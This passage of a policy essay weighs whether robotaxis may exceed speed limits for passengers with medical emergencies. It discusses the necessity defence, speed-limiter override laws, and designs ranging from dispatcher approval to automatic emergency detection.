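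Specific rules for emergency drivers can replace the general defence of necessity. According to *Director of Public Prosecutions v Harris* (1994), an emergency driver who crosses a junction against a red light cannot rely on necessity, because English regulations already specify the care the driver must take.

In New Zealand, a magistrate extended the ambulance exemption to a taxi. The driver, Gerald Elgar, had exceeded the limit while taking a woman in urgent need of maternity care to hospital. Press' *Speeding Charge Dismissed* (1948) reports that his lawyer called the prosecution almost a test case for every taxi driver. The county council's lawyer warned that private vehicles could turn into ambulances and speed. The magistrate accepted that the taxi was on "urgent ambulance service" and dismissed the charge.

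A robotaxi with a sick passenger would not meet California's conditions, since it has no siren or red light and nobody has authorised it as an emergency vehicle. Lawmakers could set equivalent conditions for robotaxis, such as approval by a dispatcher, flashing hazard lights and proof that the company has tested the software at the higher speed. The company would then know what it may do without waiting for a court to decide.

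### Planning an emergency in advance

The defence of necessity suits someone whom events have left with no real choice. Casemine summarises a Canadian ruling, *Perka*, as requiring both a loss of voluntary control and the lack of a reasonable legal alternative. A Nova Scotia court quoted the same ruling as saying that the defence must be "strictly controlled and scrupulously limited". A company that writes an emergency exception months before anyone falls ill still has voluntary control, and it has time to hire paramedics for its support desk, arrange for its cars to meet ambulances, or ask lawmakers for permission.

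Preparing for an emergency, however, doesn't make it less real when it comes. A hotel that keeps an axe for breaking down doors in a fire has planned to damage property, but few people would object if its staff used the axe to rescue a guest. A court could therefore disregard when the company wrote the code and ask whether the passenger had any lawful way to get help in time on that trip. The company would need evidence that its staff had looked for an ambulance and found that the nearest one was too far away.

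It is also unclear whose belief a court should examine. An employee who talks to the passenger and approves the extra speed can honestly and reasonably believe that a life is in danger. If the software acts alone, no person holds that belief during the trip, so the court would have to ask whether the company had good grounds to trust its program.

In California, the defence may matter less than the company's permit. The company could argue that the safety exception in its certificate to the Department of Motor Vehicles covers a passenger having a heart attack. But the exception doesn't mention illness and may be meant only for dangers on the road, so the company would be wise to ask the department before relying on it.

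### The patient and the people outside the car

Lin warns against deciding by the number of deaths alone, which would require the company to allow speeding whenever it is likely to save more people than it kills. He uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Even if diverting it is right, many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. If a speeding robotaxi kills a pedestrian, the company has caused her death, whereas a passenger who dies on a lawful drive dies of his illness.

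The trolley comparison exaggerates the pedestrian's risk. The person on the side track will certainly die, while speeding in the hospital example adds about one death per 10 million trips. That is about the risk of driving another ten miles at the average American death rate, and people drive that far for much less important reasons. But the risk is higher on a crowded street, where a pedestrian would have good reason to object.

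Consent is harder to dismiss. In 1928, a New Zealand magistrate fined a man for speeding with a doctor in the car, who was returning to the city for a consultation after seeing a patient. The Mail's *Speeding Doctors* quotes the magistrate as saying that nobody may endanger the public, "not even in attempting to save another's life". On that view, no medical emergency would justify an exception.

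Lin (2013) is less absolute. He argues that automated cars that reduce deaths overall need not violate anyone's rights, even if they kill some people who would otherwise have lived, because nobody has a right never to be the victim of an accident. This argument is less persuasive for speeding, because the company deliberately adds danger to help a customer. However, the public already accepts extra danger from ambulances, which speed under laws passed by elected governments. Unlike a company's private policy, a law for robotaxis could provide the same kind of consent.

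The passenger also has a claim on the company. In his own car he could have driven faster, and in a taxi he could have asked the driver to hurry. The robotaxi company gives its paying passenger neither option. American courts have long held that businesses carrying the public must take reasonable steps to help a passenger they know is ill.

That duty surely covers calling an ambulance, changing the destination and unlocking the doors. It less clearly covers speeding, because the company cannot owe its passenger more than he could lawfully do for himself, and if he had been driving, he would have needed the defence of necessity to exceed the limit. Driving during a heart attack would also have been dangerous, so even a robotaxi that keeps to the limit may serve him better than his own car.

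An exception that seems right for one passenger can still be a bad policy. As an invented example, suppose that 100 passengers in every million rides have a real emergency, and that one in 1,000 of the others falsely claims one to arrive sooner. About 9% of the claims are then real. If word spreads and one in 100 makes a false claim, the share falls to about 1%. On crowded streets, in a car untested at the higher speed, about 5% of heart attack claims have to be real for speeding to save as many people as it kills. The exception would meet that threshold at first but not later, even though each real patient had as strong a reason to speed as before. The company therefore has to judge the exception by all the trips on which passengers use it.

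### Overrides in human-driven cars

Speed limiters for human drivers raise a similar problem, and European Union lawmakers have already decided how drivers may override them. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers be able to switch off the intelligent speed assistance in new cars. If the system works by cutting engine power, drivers can also override it by pressing the accelerator further, according to ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*.

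The regulation's preamble, as reproduced by the legal monitoring site Lexaris, says the off switch is there because bad weather or conflicting road markings can cause false warnings. That reason is unrelated to hospital trips, but a driver with a sick passenger can also use the switch without asking anyone first.

American limiter laws are stricter because they target people with a record of dangerous speeding. By mid-2026, eight states and the District of Columbia had such laws, according to Families for Safe Streets' *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026), a campaign group's summary. The rules on overrides vary:

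| Text | Permitted excess | Limit on use | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State, passed 2025 | No figure | Three times a month | Overtaking a slower vehicle |
| Florida bill, 2026 | 10 mph | One minute, twice a month | Avoiding a crash or hazard, or otherwise driving safely |
| Model act, 2026 | 5 mph | Each state decides | None given |

Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to accountability for persons for speeding* (2025) keeps the driver "exclusively responsible" for driving lawfully. It ties the speed limiter's override to an existing provision, *Minimum speed regulation*, which lets a driver exceed the limit only while passing a slower vehicle. The limiters become mandatory in January 2029, according to the truckers' magazine Land Line.

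The Florida House of Representatives' bill *An act relating to intelligent speed assistance devices* (2026) describes its override as "for emergency use", but its examples concern the road rather than illness. The override would hardly help a patient, since driving at 40 mph instead of 30 for one minute saves 20 seconds. Florida is not on the campaign group's list of states that have passed limiter laws.

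The *Model Intelligent Speed Assistance Act* (2026), from the association of American motor vehicle agencies (AAMVA), allows vehicles to exceed the limit only briefly and has no medical exception, but it provides for recording the date, time and duration of every override.

None of these rules requires a driver to prove an emergency before speeding. The driver can make that decision because the police can question and charge him afterwards. A robotaxi passenger isn't responsible for the driving, so the company would need some other check on false claims. It could still use the same caps on speed, duration and number of uses, and likewise record each override.

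### Keeping the limit and saving time elsewhere

The simplest design has no emergency exception. When a passenger reports chest pain, remote support staff open a call with him and a 911 dispatcher. The dispatcher decides whether the car should stop for an ambulance, drive to meet one, or continue to a suitable hospital. The staff then change the destination and warn the hospital, while the car stays within the speed limit.

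Meeting an ambulance or choosing the right hospital can save more time than speeding, as the earlier figures show. A city could also give the car green lights, as some cities do for ambulances. Avoiding two 40-second red lights would save as much time as driving at 65 km/h instead of 50 km/h for most of an 8 km trip. The city would have to control the signals, because giving the car a green light also stops cross traffic.

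The design needs few safeguards against abuse, because a passenger who lies will end up at a hospital or facing an ambulance crew, which does not help him if he is late for a flight. He would still waste the crew's time, so the company should be able to close the accounts of people who lie repeatedly. The car would also need a fallback if the connection fails, such as driving to the nearest suitable emergency department stored in its map.

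If the car keeps to the speed limit in an emergency, someone bleeding heavily near a hospital might die when a faster drive would have saved him. Such cases are probably rare in the cities where robotaxis operate, but a company that chooses this design has to accept that they can happen.

Waymo's public position is closest to this design, because its exception for "extraordinary circumstances" on freeways refers to safety and does not mention a passenger's health.

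### Approval by a dispatcher or remote support

A person outside the car could approve a temporary increase in speed. Remote support would speak to the passenger, check the cabin camera and bring in a 911 dispatcher. The dispatcher would first consider whether the car should stop or meet an ambulance. If neither would help, the dispatcher could approve, for example, up to 15 km/h over the limit for five minutes on roads where the company had already tested its cars at that speed.

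The planner would still set the speed for each stretch and slow down for pedestrians or a wet road. The permission would lapse after five minutes, or earlier if the dispatcher cancelled it. The company would keep a record of the call and the car's speed for the regulator.

A dispatcher is a better judge than an employee of the company. He knows where the ambulances are, has a standard set of medical questions, and gains nothing from pleasing the customer. But he would need legal authority to approve speeding by a private car, and his employer would need protection if the car then killed someone. Company staff could act alone only under a much tighter cap.

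Waiting for approval delays the patient by less than the wait itself, because the car keeps moving towards the hospital. If approval takes a minute and the car drives at 50 km/h instead of 65 during that time, the patient arrives about 14 seconds later. A dropped connection or an overloaded dispatch centre would delay him more.

Over time, staff could come to approve emergency requests to exceed the speed limit automatically. People will blame an employee who refuses a request if the passenger dies, while the chance that an approval leads to a fatal crash is tiny, so approving protects him even when the claim is weak. The regulator could check for this by comparing approvals with the hospitals' findings. If nearly all the approved passengers turn out to be healthy, the staff are not filtering claims.

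A passenger could also lie to the dispatcher, but describing false symptoms to a person takes more nerve than touching a screen, and making a false emergency call is a crime in many places.

Hackers are another danger. Lin points out that remote control of cars offers an easy path for "cyber-carjackers". Someone who broke into the approval system could make many cars speed at once. Each car should therefore have a built-in cap on how far it can exceed the speed limit, which remote commands cannot raise.

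### A button for the passenger

A passenger could press and hold an emergency button and confirm that someone needed urgent treatment. Without waiting for approval, the car would call 911, head for the nearest suitable hospital and exceed the speed limit, up to a fixed cap. Staff could cancel the extra speed after talking to the passenger.

The most useful safeguard is to have the button take people only to an emergency department, because commuters and people late for flights would then have little reason to press it. It would still attract pranksters, people who like going fast, and hospital visitors or staff already going there. A limit on the number of uses, like the one in the Florida bill, would prevent some of this misuse.

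The company could charge for false alarms, but that would also deter honest people. Someone with chest pain often cannot tell a heart attack from indigestion, and a poor passenger might decide not to risk the fee. It would be fairer to penalise only passengers who clearly lied, and to accept reasonable mistakes, as Austrian law does.

Honest passengers can also choose badly. A woman whose husband has stopped breathing may want the fastest possible drive, even though he needs chest compressions and a defibrillator. If pressing a button makes the car speed at once, the car may travel several hundred metres before a dispatcher can tell her to stop. An unconscious passenger travelling alone cannot press the button.

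If the button sent the request to a dispatcher instead of raising the speed, the patient would lose only seconds and the dispatcher could choose a better response.

### The car's own judgement

In the last design, the car detects the emergency itself. It would use cameras, a microphone and perhaps a radar that measures breathing to pick up signs such as a collapse or a cry of pain. If the estimated probability of an emergency passed a threshold, the car would change its destination and raise its speed limit.

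The software must be extremely accurate because medical emergencies are so rare. Suppose again that one ride in 10,000 involves an emergency. A detector that catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of other rides would raise about 100 false alarms for every real emergency. In each false alarm, a healthy passenger would find the car speeding towards a hospital. People already have trouble judging whether a passenger is ill, as the calls about sleeping passengers in Austin show.

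The car could ask the passenger if he is fine before it acts, and cancel the alarm if he says yes. That would remove most false alarms from people who are awake, but not those from heavy sleepers or drunk passengers who don't answer. Testing would also be difficult because the company would need many recordings of real medical emergencies. Passengers also might not want the company to monitor their bodies on every ride.

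Even if a car correctly detects a medical emergency, that may be a poor reason to speed. A collapse is one of the easiest signs to detect, but if it means cardiac arrest, the car should stop where someone can help. Heart attacks and strokes can be harder to see, but a passenger who is awake can describe the symptoms to a dispatcher.

Passengers could learn to fake a collapse, but the company's choices could do more harm. If it lowered the threshold for detecting an emergency in a software update, cars across the fleet would start speeding for weaker signs of illness, without anyone on those trips having decided that the danger was worth it.

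The same detector would be much more useful if it only alerted remote support. A false alarm would then usually lead only to a short conversation, and a real one would bring help to a passenger who could not ask for it.
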